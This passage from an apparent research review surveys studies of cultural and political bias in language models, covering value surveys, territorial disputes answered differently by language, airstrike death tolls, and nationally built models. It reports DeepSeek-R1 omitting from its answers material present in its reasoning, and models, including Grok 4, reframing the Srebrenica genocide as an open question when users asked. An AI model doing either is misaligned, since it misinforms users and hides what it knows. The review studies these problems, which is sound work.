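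In 2024, Tao and colleagues reached a similar result with five GPT models. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, they asked each model ten survey questions and placed its answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, using the same statistical procedure as for 107 countries. All five models landed near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models by asking them for advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to take a job abroad when one's ageing parents need help. For each of nine countries, the prompts came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. Together with plain English prompts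 for the United States, these produced 840 answers.

Two other language models rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a baseline for the user's country, taken from the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the baseline. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan, the only country with a negative figure. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models give Western, individualist advice to most of the world and treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype.

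A problem with the baseline undermines these figures. The paper identifies the survey questions by number, but four of the five numbers belong to questions on other subjects in the World Values Survey's questionnaire.

| Question | Subject according to the audit | Subject in the questionnaire | Dilemmas that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion | 2 |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | 2 |
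| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | 2 |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | 3 |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | 1 |

If the numbers are right and the labels wrong, the audit takes advice to a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career and compares it with her country's confidence in universities. This is likely, because the values for the question labelled "authority" put China at one end of the scale and Mexico at the other, as one would expect for confidence in the government.

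The scale also limits how far advice can differ from a country's baseline. Japan's baseline is 5.00, the maximum, for four of the ten dilemmas, so its gap on those four can't be positive. Nigeria's baseline is 1.00 or 1.09 for four dilemmas, so its gap there can hardly be negative. Adding each country's gap to its average baseline gives the score of the advice itself, which was about 3.9 for Nigeria, 3.7 for Japan, 3.0 for India and 4.2 for Germany. Nigerians and Japanese therefore received almost equally individualist advice, and their gaps of +1.85 and −0.43 differ almost entirely because their baselines differ.

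Some of the audit's findings don't depend on the baseline. One judge also rated how strongly the advice favoured personal autonomy, and the three models averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. When the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, with no significant change for GPT-5.4. These ratings are also uncertain, because the judges knew the user's country and agreed only moderately with each other (a correlation of 0.58). The audit is reasonable evidence that these models lean towards personal choice, but it can't show how far that lean departs from what Nigerians or Japanese people think.

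### Chinese models and American values

Studies differ on whether a model's values come from its developer's country. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found that Chinese models don't answer more like Chinese people, whereas *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* concludes that models reflect the country where they were built. The two studies used different questions and different models.

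| | Haslett and colleagues | *Natural Debate Statements* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 Chinese, 10 American | 2 Chinese, 2 American |
| Questions | 36 statements about morality, and 19 acts to rate as justifiable or not | 281 statements from the debating website Kialo |
| Human baseline | Individual answers from 1,032 people on the first set and 5,165 on the second | National scores on six cultural dimensions defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede |
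| What they compared | Whether each model is closer to Chinese or to American respondents | Whether Chinese and American models differ in the same direction as the two populations |

Haslett and colleagues asked every question 20 times in English and in Chinese, with prompts that specified a Chinese nationality, an American one or none. They standardised the answers so that only their relative pattern counted, then computed the cosine similarity between each model and each person, which is 1 for the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. All 20 models were more similar to the Americans than to the Chinese respondents. On the 19 acts from the World Values Survey, the difference in similarity was about 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller in Chinese models than in American ones. Matching the prompt's language to the respondents' raised the similarity by about 0.04, and so did matching the nationality.

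A few subjects produced much of the difference. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. On the moral statements, the difference came mainly from care for people who suffer, which Americans and models rated far higher than Chinese respondents did. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones.

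The moral statements separate the two populations poorly. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so an "American" result on these statements is weak evidence by itself. But the models' answers leaned towards Americans far more strongly than those averages did, and the 19 acts distinguished the two populations as expected.

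The debate-statement study tested whether GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 agreed with statements such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Disagreeing with that statement counted as accepting unequal power. In the study's main comparison, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as the two populations on all six dimensions. But this comparison leaves out the statements on which the two groups of models agreed, which makes the groups look further apart than they are.

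The paper also gives each model's average score over all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to +2. American models answered in English and Chinese models in Chinese.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
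| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On every dimension, the two American models are further apart than the American average is from the Chinese average. DeepSeek is close to Llama on most of them and scores highest of the four models on indulgence, although Chinese culture scores low on it. Qwen fits the Chinese pattern much better. With two models per country, one unusual model can create or hide a national difference.

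The labels add further doubt because the same four models decided which dimension each statement belonged to and how to score agreement with it. Four people checked a sample of the labels and mostly accepted them, but the checkers came from the United States and Europe. Many of the statements concern Western controversies, such as Brexit and the Electoral College.

The two conclusions could still both be true. Suppose 80% of Americans and 20% of Chinese people accept some practice, while American models accept it 80% of the time and Chinese models 70%. All the models are then closer to American opinion, but the Chinese models are closer to Chinese opinion than the American models are. The 0.03 that Haslett and colleagues measured is a small difference of this kind.

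The choice of subject may matter even more. Questions about sexual morality accounted for much of the difference in one study, while the other study covered internships, working hours and renewable energy. Neither tested what models write about the Communist Party. On that subject, Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable of the models they compared. A Chinese model can therefore be liberal about divorce and still repeat the government's position on its leaders.

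The evidence for an American lean is stronger on private morality because it comes from more models and from the answers of individual people. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared small models from the United States, Poland and China with respondents from the same three countries, and also found that models did not match respondents from their own country any better. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worse than any other model matched any population. Researchers could settle most of the dispute by asking the same large group of models both sets of questions and keeping every answer.

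### Naming a country in the prompt

The easiest remedy for a Western default is to tell the model whose view to give. When Durmus and colleagues added the question "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", the model's answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that in Tao and colleagues' work, naming a country brought later GPT models' answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81% of countries, but not for the rest.

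A higher average similarity can hide a stereotype. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model in the 2023 study chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default. When asked to answer as a Russian, it did so 73.9% of the time, citing Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. This greatly overstated Russian disapproval, which the default answer had understated. Only about 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable", the same share as in the United States, and 42.1% called such sex acceptable.

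Models may also blur the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portraits of many countries with survey results on six dimensions. The portraits clustered near the middle of almost every scale, while the real countries were much more spread out. A country with moderate opinions could therefore seem well represented even if its portrait reflected nothing specific to it.

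A more detailed prompt can help models reflect a country's opinions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) gave three small open models either a country's name or a profile of its typical survey answers. It then asked them to choose between two courses of action in invented situations, such as whether to support replacing religious holidays at work with elective ones. The profile brought the models closer to real opinion than the name alone, especially for Vietnam and India. The models could therefore express these values once the prompt described them, but a user who has to supply a country's survey results gains little from asking the model.

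When the team asked the survey questions directly, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10% with the country's name to 30% with the profile. Qwen chose 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale in 40% of its answers. A researcher who plots such answers on a cultural map may be measuring the model's caution rather than cultural values.

The effect of a country prompt also varies between models. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes a test in which models judged a friend's symptoms of depression. They gave more severe assessments, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when the description was in English than in Chinese. Telling the models that they were born and living in China also changed the assessments, but how much seemed to depend on the model. A company that relies on such a prompt would have to retest it with each new model.

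### Answers that depend on the test

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether these surveys measure a property of the model at all. They identify three assumptions behind the method:

- **Stability**: the match with a culture belongs to the model and doesn't result from the design of the test.
- **Extrapolability**: a match on a few issues predicts a match on others.
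- **Steerability**: a prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture.

They tested five leading models, and all three assumptions failed. Because extrapolability failed, 19 questions about personal morality can't establish whether the Chinese models have "American values" in general.

Some researchers hoped to get more stable results by making models choose between two options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and 15 countries. The models chose which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes", a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy. Each question came either on its own or as part of a writing task, which was a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The team asked every question with the countries in both orders, and about 20% of the choices changed with the order.

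The team kept only the choices that stayed the same after the swap and compared every pair of tasks for each model and trait. In 37% of these 300 comparisons, the task significantly changed the model's preferences. Changing the task had a far larger effect than rewording the prompt or making the model's word choice more random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least sensitive, so more capable models don't necessarily give more stable answers.

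The bare question, which most surveys of models use, made all five models more favourable to rich countries than they were on average across tasks, while the video script made them less favourable. On matters of taste, the Chinese model Qwen, the French model Mistral and the American model Claude all leaned towards poorer countries, which is further evidence that a developer's nationality doesn't determine a model's preferences.

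The same team asked models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different regions. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same across tasks, but the implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

Haslett and colleagues found the same lean in all 20 models, in two languages and with different nationalities in the prompt, so the direction of their result probably holds despite the instability. A ranking that puts a model slightly closer to Canada than to Germany can't be relied on unless the researchers have repeated the test with other wordings and tasks.

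### Models adapted to one country

Developers can train a model further for a particular population instead of relying on prompts. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with people. Its dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 150 participants in each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They filled in two value questionnaires and answered over 6,000 questions about concrete situations, which they had chosen as realistic and important in their own culture.

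The team then tested ordinary models, models built for the region and models they had trained on cultural data. They measured how far each model's distribution of values was from that of all the participants in a country. Telling a model which culture or kind of person to represent improved the match for all three types. Random subsets of the participants still represented the full group better than any of the models did.

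The models' answers varied less than the people's, which fits the loss of disagreement that Ziaei traced to instruction tuning. The models generally matched adults under 45 better than older ones. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Participants had described their own values and those they thought their community held, and the models were nearly always closer to the latter. A model adapted to Korea may therefore reproduce the values Koreans think other Koreans hold.

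These gaps matter because differences within a country can be nearly as large as differences between countries. On one of the questionnaires, differences averaged 0.306 between demographic groups in the same culture and 0.354 between cultures.

A related problem is that training a model towards some people's answers can move it away from other people's. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples from the five groups it had matched worst. This reduced its overall mismatch by 16.8%, but its worst matches, which had been with Americans, were now with elderly Chinese people.

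Yao and colleagues also tested whether questionnaires predict what people consider important in a concrete situation. They used each participant's questionnaire to guess which of two values that person would put first, and were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants' priorities changed with the subject. They gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction on questions about law and justice, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity on personal life choices. A language model sorted the participants' stated values into categories, so sorting errors may partly explain the weak prediction.

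If questionnaires reveal so little about people's priorities in particular situations, a model that matches a country's survey answers may still give advice that people there find strange. This is a reason for developers to collect answers to realistic questions from the people concerned, as Yao and colleagues did, instead of tuning a model to survey averages.

### Possible causes of the skew

Surveys show that many models lean towards Western answers on personal morality, but they don't identify training data as the cause. Every survey of finished models compares systems that differ in their pretraining text, their post-training and much else. Haslett and colleagues say that they "can only speculate" about why Chinese models answer like Americans, and they offer several explanations:

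- English makes up a large share of the web text from which developers draw.
- Some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the output of American ones. OpenAI has alleged this of DeepSeek.
- Post-training teaches models to avoid harm, which overlaps with the care for others that Americans rated so highly and Chinese respondents didn't.

The debate-statement study presents post-training as the more plausible source of national values, although it didn't measure the effect of any training stage. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work in which finished chat models leaned left on political tests while base models were comparatively neutral. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human ratings and found no strong effect on whose opinions their model's answers resembled. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model's answers can move left without moving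 closer to the opinions held in another country.

A skew may also be intentional. A developer who teaches a model never to endorse hitting children will move its answers further from those of populations that accept corporal punishment, whatever the corpus contains. This gap affects the survey score in the same way as one caused by the model's ignorance of the country.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their training text and give them the same survey. In the closest experiment so far, by Mukherjee and colleagues, labels on news articles did not improve results on a test built from the World Values Survey. That experiment changed the labels but not the amount of text from each country.

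A check that needs fewer resources is to survey one model at every stage of its training. If a Chinese base model already gives American answers about divorce and homosexuality, its corpus is the more likely source, and adding Chinese text might change those answers. If the American answers appear only after instruction tuning, the developer should start with the example answers used in that tuning.

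## Contested borders and wars: do answers change with the language

Two countries can value obedience differently without either being wrong. But governments also disagree about who owns a peninsula and how many people an airstrike killed. If a model gives each side its own media's account, at least one side gets a wrong or incomplete answer.

### One question in 49 languages

An early test, BORDERLINES, covers 251 disputed territories from a list on English Wikipedia. To build it, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, wrote the template "Is XX a territory of YY or ZZ?" and translated it by machine into 49 languages. They translated the names of places and countries separately and then filled in the blanks, so that the software could not word the question differently for each dispute. They asked about each territory in the main language of every claimant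 and in English, and scored a model's consistency as

pairs of answers that name the same country / all pairs of answers

When asked about Crimea in Russian, GPT-4 chose Russia and added that other countries do not recognise the 2014 annexation. When asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and added that Russia had annexed the peninsula. If the English answer was also Ukraine, one of the three pairs of answers agrees, so the consistency is 33%. GPT-4's average consistency over all territories was 71%.

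The two answers about Crimea contain almost the same facts. They contradict each other mainly because the prompt told the model to pick one of the countries and avoid saying "Unknown". A test that allowed longer answers might have shown much less disagreement.

The team also devised the bias score later used in the experiment with state media searches. The score is 0% if the language makes no difference, and GPT-4 scored 22%. Its score rose to 34% when it had to begin with "As a citizen of" the country whose language the question was in. The score fell to 10% when the model had to begin with "As a UN peacekeeper" and follow the territory's internationally recognised status. It stayed at 22% when the model had to consider the territory's main language and religion first.

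The table shows the answers for three disputes. "Beijing" and "Taipei" stand for the two governments that claim Taiwan.

| Prompt | Crimea (Russian / Ukrainian) | Taiwan (simplified / traditional Chinese) | Golan Heights (Hebrew / Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Russia / Ukraine | Taipei / Taipei | Israel / Israel |
| Citizen | Russia / Ukraine | Beijing / Taipei | Israel / Syria |
| UN peacekeeper | Ukraine / Ukraine | Beijing / Taipei | Israel / Syria |
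| Language and religion | Ukraine / Russia | Taipei / Taipei | Israel / Syria |

The peacekeeper prompt made the answers about Crimea agree across languages, but the answers about Taiwan and the Golan Heights, which had agreed under the plain prompt, no longer did. An instruction to be neutral therefore doesn't guarantee the same answer in every language, even when it names a standard.

Newer models do better on Crimea. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked "Who owns Crimea?" and 23 other political questions. Six models, including GPT-5, answered Ukraine in both Russian and Ukrainian, and didn't change their answer when the prompt included an argument for Russia. Models were less consistent on other disputes. Across seven issues between countries with different languages, they switched sides with the language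 in 36.7% of cases. On the Aegean islands, for example, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish. Models may do better on Crimea because developers check that dispute most carefully.

### Twenty statements about Ukraine

The broadest test so far looks at degrees of agreement instead of a choice between countries. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, wrote ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian side. One pair blames the war on NATO's expansion or on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. The others cover:

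- Russia's motives for invading
- whether NATO membership for Ukraine justified force
- who needed protection
- the two claims to Crimea
- the interests of people in Russian-controlled areas
- Western military aid
- sanctions
- Crimea's place in a peace settlement
- Ukraine's freedom to choose its alliances

GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored their agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages (counting different scripts separately), which produced 67,200 scores. Chupilkin then calculated

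balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance can run from −100, which is entirely pro-Ukrainian, to 100. It was negative in every language.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin (simplified characters) | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

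Chupilkin also gave each of 197 countries the average balance of its official languages. The mean across countries was −47.9. Russian is 3 points from that mean and Ukrainian is 23 points from it, so the gap between the two languages comes mostly from unusually pro-Ukrainian answers in Ukrainian. The models were slightly more favourable to Russia in Mandarin than in Russian.

The national scores correlate with real political divisions. Countries whose languages produced more Russia-leaning answers tended to view Russia more favourably (correlation 0.57 across 35 countries) and to support Ukraine less often in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183). Among 41 donors, countries with more Russia-leaning scores tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71). All three models showed these patterns, and removing any one pair of statements barely changed the order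 of the countries.

Weaker performance in some languages could produce part of the pattern. Suppose a model gives the pro-Russian statements 20 points and the pro-Ukrainian ones 70 in a language it handles well, for a balance of −50. In a language it handles poorly, both scores might move halfway towards 50, to 35 and 60. The balance would then be −25, which looks more favourable to Russia although the model has learned nothing pro-Russian. Many of the languages with little training text are African or Asian, and so are many of the governments that abstained in the UN votes. Chupilkin checked the translations only by machine. Adding statements that nobody disputes would show whether scores generally move towards 50 in languages with little training text.

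That can't be the whole explanation, because the balance was more pro-Ukrainian in Latvian and Estonian than in Mandarin, which has far more training text. Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime messaging spread into other languages and then into the corpora. This would fit the link between press freedom and pro-government answers, but the study did not trace any statement to training text.

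Language may often change how strongly a model's answers favour one side without changing which side they favour. This could explain why Chupilkin's results seem to contradict an earlier study, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), in which four models seldom changed position on international conflicts when the questions switched from English to French, Russian or Chinese. The answers in Chupilkin's data favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, so a study that recorded only the favoured side would have found no change there either.

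### How many people an airstrike killed

Most of Chupilkin's statements concern blame and justification, which are matters of judgement, but a death toll is a matter of fact even when nobody knows the exact number. For *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2025), Steinert and Kazenwadel randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a conflict database. They gave GPT-3.5 the date and place of each strike and asked how many people had died, repeating the question 50 times in each side's language.

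The average estimate was 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The model also denied the strike or described a different event more often in the attacker's language. It did so 50 times in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish but never in Kurdish. Several Turkish answers described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave. When asked more generally what had happened, the model mentioned dead children six times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew.

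Where Steinert and Kazenwadel found Arabic news reports of a strike, the tolls matched the conflict database, while GPT-3.5's estimates were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic. The news archives therefore don't support the conclusion that Hebrew sources play down the deaths and Arabic sources report or exaggerate them. The researchers think the model confused little-known strikes with deadlier, more famous ones, or with totals for a whole war. In the Turkish archive, they found a report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes.

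GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but GPT-4 showed the same pattern on a smaller sample of ten strikes per conflict. A current assistant that searches the web could look up many of these strikes. Searching would help least with events like the Turkish strikes, where the press in one language published almost no figures, unless the assistant also searched in other languages.

### Why the answer changes

A model may answer the same question differently in another language because the training text differs between languages, because the model adapts to the kind of user the language suggests, or because the developer added rules after pretraining. The remedy depends on the cause, since adding training text won't remove a developer's rule.

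BORDERLINES provides some evidence that the differences between languages come from the pretraining text. The 7.1-billion-parameter base model BLOOM had a bias score of 94% before any post-training, and the score fell to 37% after instruction tuning. Another base model, mT5, scored only 2% at its largest size, so pretraining on many languages doesn't always produce a large gap.

The two sides' texts differ in subject as well as in wording. In the Russian- and Ukrainian-language state media that *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* examined, Russian outlets supplied 96% of the factual statements about the bridge from Russia to Crimea and 65% of those about the 2014 referendum. The two sides supplied almost equal numbers of statements about the 2018 naval clash near the bridge. A model could therefore learn the same total amount from both sides but still learn more from one side about some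 parts of the dispute.

Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tried to separate the effect of a model's main training language from that of the question's language. They asked about four East Asian disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, using four types of question. On the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, 12 of a Korean model's 16 answers supported Korea's claim and one supported Japan's, so the model's main training language mattered much more than the language of the question. A Chinese model's answers about the islands that China and Japan both claim were more evenly split, with seven supporting China and six supporting Japan.

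When Kim and Kim instead asked questions such as "What is your country's name?", the answers mostly followed the language of the question. Models may therefore guess a user's country from the language when a question requires them to assume a country. The models tested were small and are now old, and the sample was only 16 answers per dispute.

A researcher could test whether a model's answers about Crimea vary because of its training text or because it adapts to the user by asking in Russian for a user in Kyiv and in Ukrainian for a user in Moscow. Adaptation would be the more likely cause if the answer followed the user's city, and training text if it followed the language. In Li and colleagues' citizen prompt, the nationality always matched the language, so their results can't distinguish the two.

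The clearest evidence of added rules comes from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had censored at least one article. For 12 topics, the service returned an error message or nothing. For another 72, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. This happened most often on legal institutions, politics and history. It never happened with 20 topics unrelated to China, but that difference could be due to chance, because even at a rate of about 11%, a sample of 20 would contain no such case roughly one time in ten.

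Those words could have come from the question, so their presence in the reasoning doesn't prove that the model knew much about the topic. In a second, more informative comparison, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had it write an answer. Words such as "facts", "transparency" and "government" often appeared in V3's answers but not in R1's. Some of the difference may be stylistic, since R1 also left out harmless words such as "dimension" and "core".

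The audit suggests that R1 sometimes leaves material out of its answers that is already in its reasoning. Missing training text can't explain this. The audit doesn't show whether R1 learned to do this in post-training or whether separate software filters the answers, though the error message for four topics, "Content Exists Risk", points to separate software in those cases. The audit used only Chinese prompts, so it can't show whether the rules are looser in English. It would also miss any topic that R1 avoids in both its reasoning and its answer.

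Rules can also make answers more alike across languages. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models judge moral dilemmas, such as whether to pay an official for a permit, in nine languages. When a story only hinted at unreliable institutions, the judgements differed more between languages than they did for ordinary personal dilemmas. When the story stated the problem openly, they didn't differ significantly more than for personal dilemmas. Powdthavee suspects that explicit wording triggers a response that post-training has made uniform. The evidence is weak, because the direct comparison between the two kinds of story narrowly missed statistical significance.

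If borders work the same way, a model could give the same answer to "Who owns Crimea?" in every language, yet when filling in an address, put Simferopol, the peninsula's capital, in different countries depending on the language. Tests should include such indirect requests, which are probably more common than direct questions about sovereignty.

### What a good answer looks like

A dispute can be about status, such as whose territory Crimea is, or about events, such as whether Russian soldiers took part in the takeover of Crimea in early 2014. The Russian government at first denied that they had, but Vladimir Putin confirmed it that April. A developer could train a model to give the same answer in every language, to attribute each claim to the side that makes it, or to give the answer that prevails where the language is spoken.

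| Policy | Whose territory is Crimea? | Did Russian soldiers take part in the takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in every language | Ukraine's, if the standard is recognition by most states | Yes |
| Attributed account | Russia has controlled it since 2014 and claims it. Ukraine also claims it, and most states regard it as Ukrainian. | Ukraine said so, Russia denied it, and Putin later confirmed it. |
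| Local answer | Russia's in Russian, Ukraine's in Ukrainian | In March 2014, no in Russian and yes in Ukrainian |

A single answer works well for the event, because the soldiers were either there or not. A one-word answer about status depends on an unstated standard. If the standard is recognition, the answer is Ukraine, whose borders the UN General Assembly affirmed in March 2014 by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Russia is the answer if the standard is control, which matters to someone planning a journey who needs to know whose border guards are there. BORDERLINES mixes the two standards, since it asks whose territory a place is but checks the answer against who controls it. Even control doesn't always give one answer, because Wikipedia's list names no single controlling country for 90 of the 251 territories.

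An attributed account avoids this problem by stating control, claims and recognition separately. Like Overton pluralism, it requires a model that has learned both sides' arguments or can look them up, but it must also include facts that both sides agree on.

Answers that attribute each claim can still differ between languages. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 inventions that more than one country claims. About 95% of answers named a rival or acknowledged a dispute. Yet in answers about radio, the Russian pioneer Alexander Popov appeared 85% of the time in Russian and about 48% of the time in other languages, while his Italian rival Guglielmo Marconi appeared almost always in every language. Developers should therefore check which claims an answer includes, as well as whether it mentions a dispute. For Crimea,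 they could list the main arguments on each side and count how many appear in each language.

Attributing each account of an event to the side that holds it can create false balance. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested nine model configurations in simulated conversations about real conflicts. When users pressed for "balance" on well-documented atrocities, five of the nine failed in at least 80% of conversations. In one case, a user wanted a summary of the Srebrenica massacre to treat whether it was genocide as an open question. Grok 4 changed the title to "The Srebrenica Events" and presented the legal finding as one perspective among others, although two international courts had ruled that the massacre was genocide.

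Each of those percentages comes from only 15 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4, one of the tested models, did the scoring. The users also asked for the distortion, so the failures may reflect a tendency to comply with users more than a policy of attribution. But a model trained to give both sides by default would need to detect when the evidence has settled a question. The table's attributed account of the soldiers in Crimea is adequate only because it includes Putin's confirmation.

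The local answer has a commercial precedent in Google Maps, which since 2014 has drawn Crimea's border differently for users in Russia than for others. But the language someone uses with a chatbot is a poor guide to where they live or which side they take. Millions of Ukrainians speak Russian, as do most people in Crimea, and choosing answers by language would give all of them the Russian government's answer. It would also hide the dispute from the people it affects most. Local answers suit names better than facts. A model can call the islets Dokdo in Korean and Takeshima in Japanese, provided that it describes who controls and who claims them the same way in both languages.

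For questions of status, the best policy is therefore to attribute each position and give the same content in every language. For events, the model should state what the evidence supports, and mention a government's denial without treating it as equal evidence. If the evidence is incomplete, as with many airstrikes, the model should give a sourced figure or range, or say that it has none. It shouldn't average the figures from two languages. GPT-3.5's estimates in Hebrew and Arabic were both too high, so their average would have been too high.

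## What nationally built models show

A country whose views are scarce or distorted in foreign models can build its own, which supporters call a "sovereign" model. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, told a summit of governments in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite this remark and test the belief behind it in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. They found no agreed definition of a sovereign model, so they looked for models with domestic developers, locally chosen training text and a claim to be an alternative to English-centred models. Some of these projects rely less on locally chosen text than the word "sovereign" implies.

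### A Swiss model without extra Swiss text

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025 in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training both from scratch on up to 15 trillion tokens, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Most of it came from public web datasets such as FineWeb2.

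The team also collected about 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss text, consisting of court decisions, parliamentary debates, pages from Swiss web addresses and writing in Romansh, the smallest of the four national languages. About two-thirds came from the courts. They left the collection out of pretraining to keep the process "as neutral as possible". Swiss pages already in the web datasets presumably stayed in, so the model still trained on some Swiss text. Unless the team had repeated it, the whole collection would have made up less than 0.05% of the training text. But leaving it out is neutral only if the web's proportions are neutral, and they favour whoever publishes most online.

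The consent policy removed far more text. In January 2025, the team checked the robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a file barred AI crawlers, the team deleted that site's pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. Because reputable news sites opt out more often than unreliable ones, the policy probably excluded some of the best reporting.

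The team also dropped post-training data with restrictive licences. In a trial with the smaller model, this reduced its score on a general knowledge test from 53.8% to 39.1%, but its score on questions about Switzerland fell only from 59.0% to 57.9%.

To keep Apertus from reproducing copyrighted passages, its developers excluded about 2% of tokens from the training objective. They inserted passages from old books into the corpus up to 128 times, and the model generally reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen. The exceptions were famous works, such as Keats's poems, that also appear widely online. The phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used on commercial models would therefore reveal little about Apertus, but anyone can search its corpus directly.

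A second version followed in October 2026. It continues the training of the first and adds images and audio. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) call pluralism a founding goal and keep the policy of retroactive opt-outs.

### Southeast Asian models on foreign foundations

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, adapts other developers' models instead. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes versions based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma that cover 11 languages used in Southeast Asia. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the next generation started from Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a version based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. The project has therefore depended on models from three American companies and one Chinese company.

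For version 4.8, AI Singapore continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens and a 120-billion-parameter model on 33.5 billion. It gave instruction data in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese a sampling weight of 10 each, and each mathematics, science or code dataset a weight of 2.5. Khmer and Lao appear in the data list only as text paired with English translations, with a weight of 2.

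The team preferred this structured material to general web text to preserve the base model's reasoning skills. They report the mixture's languages, tasks and weights, but not its publishers, countries or licences, so outsiders can't tell how much of it expresses a Southeast Asian view.

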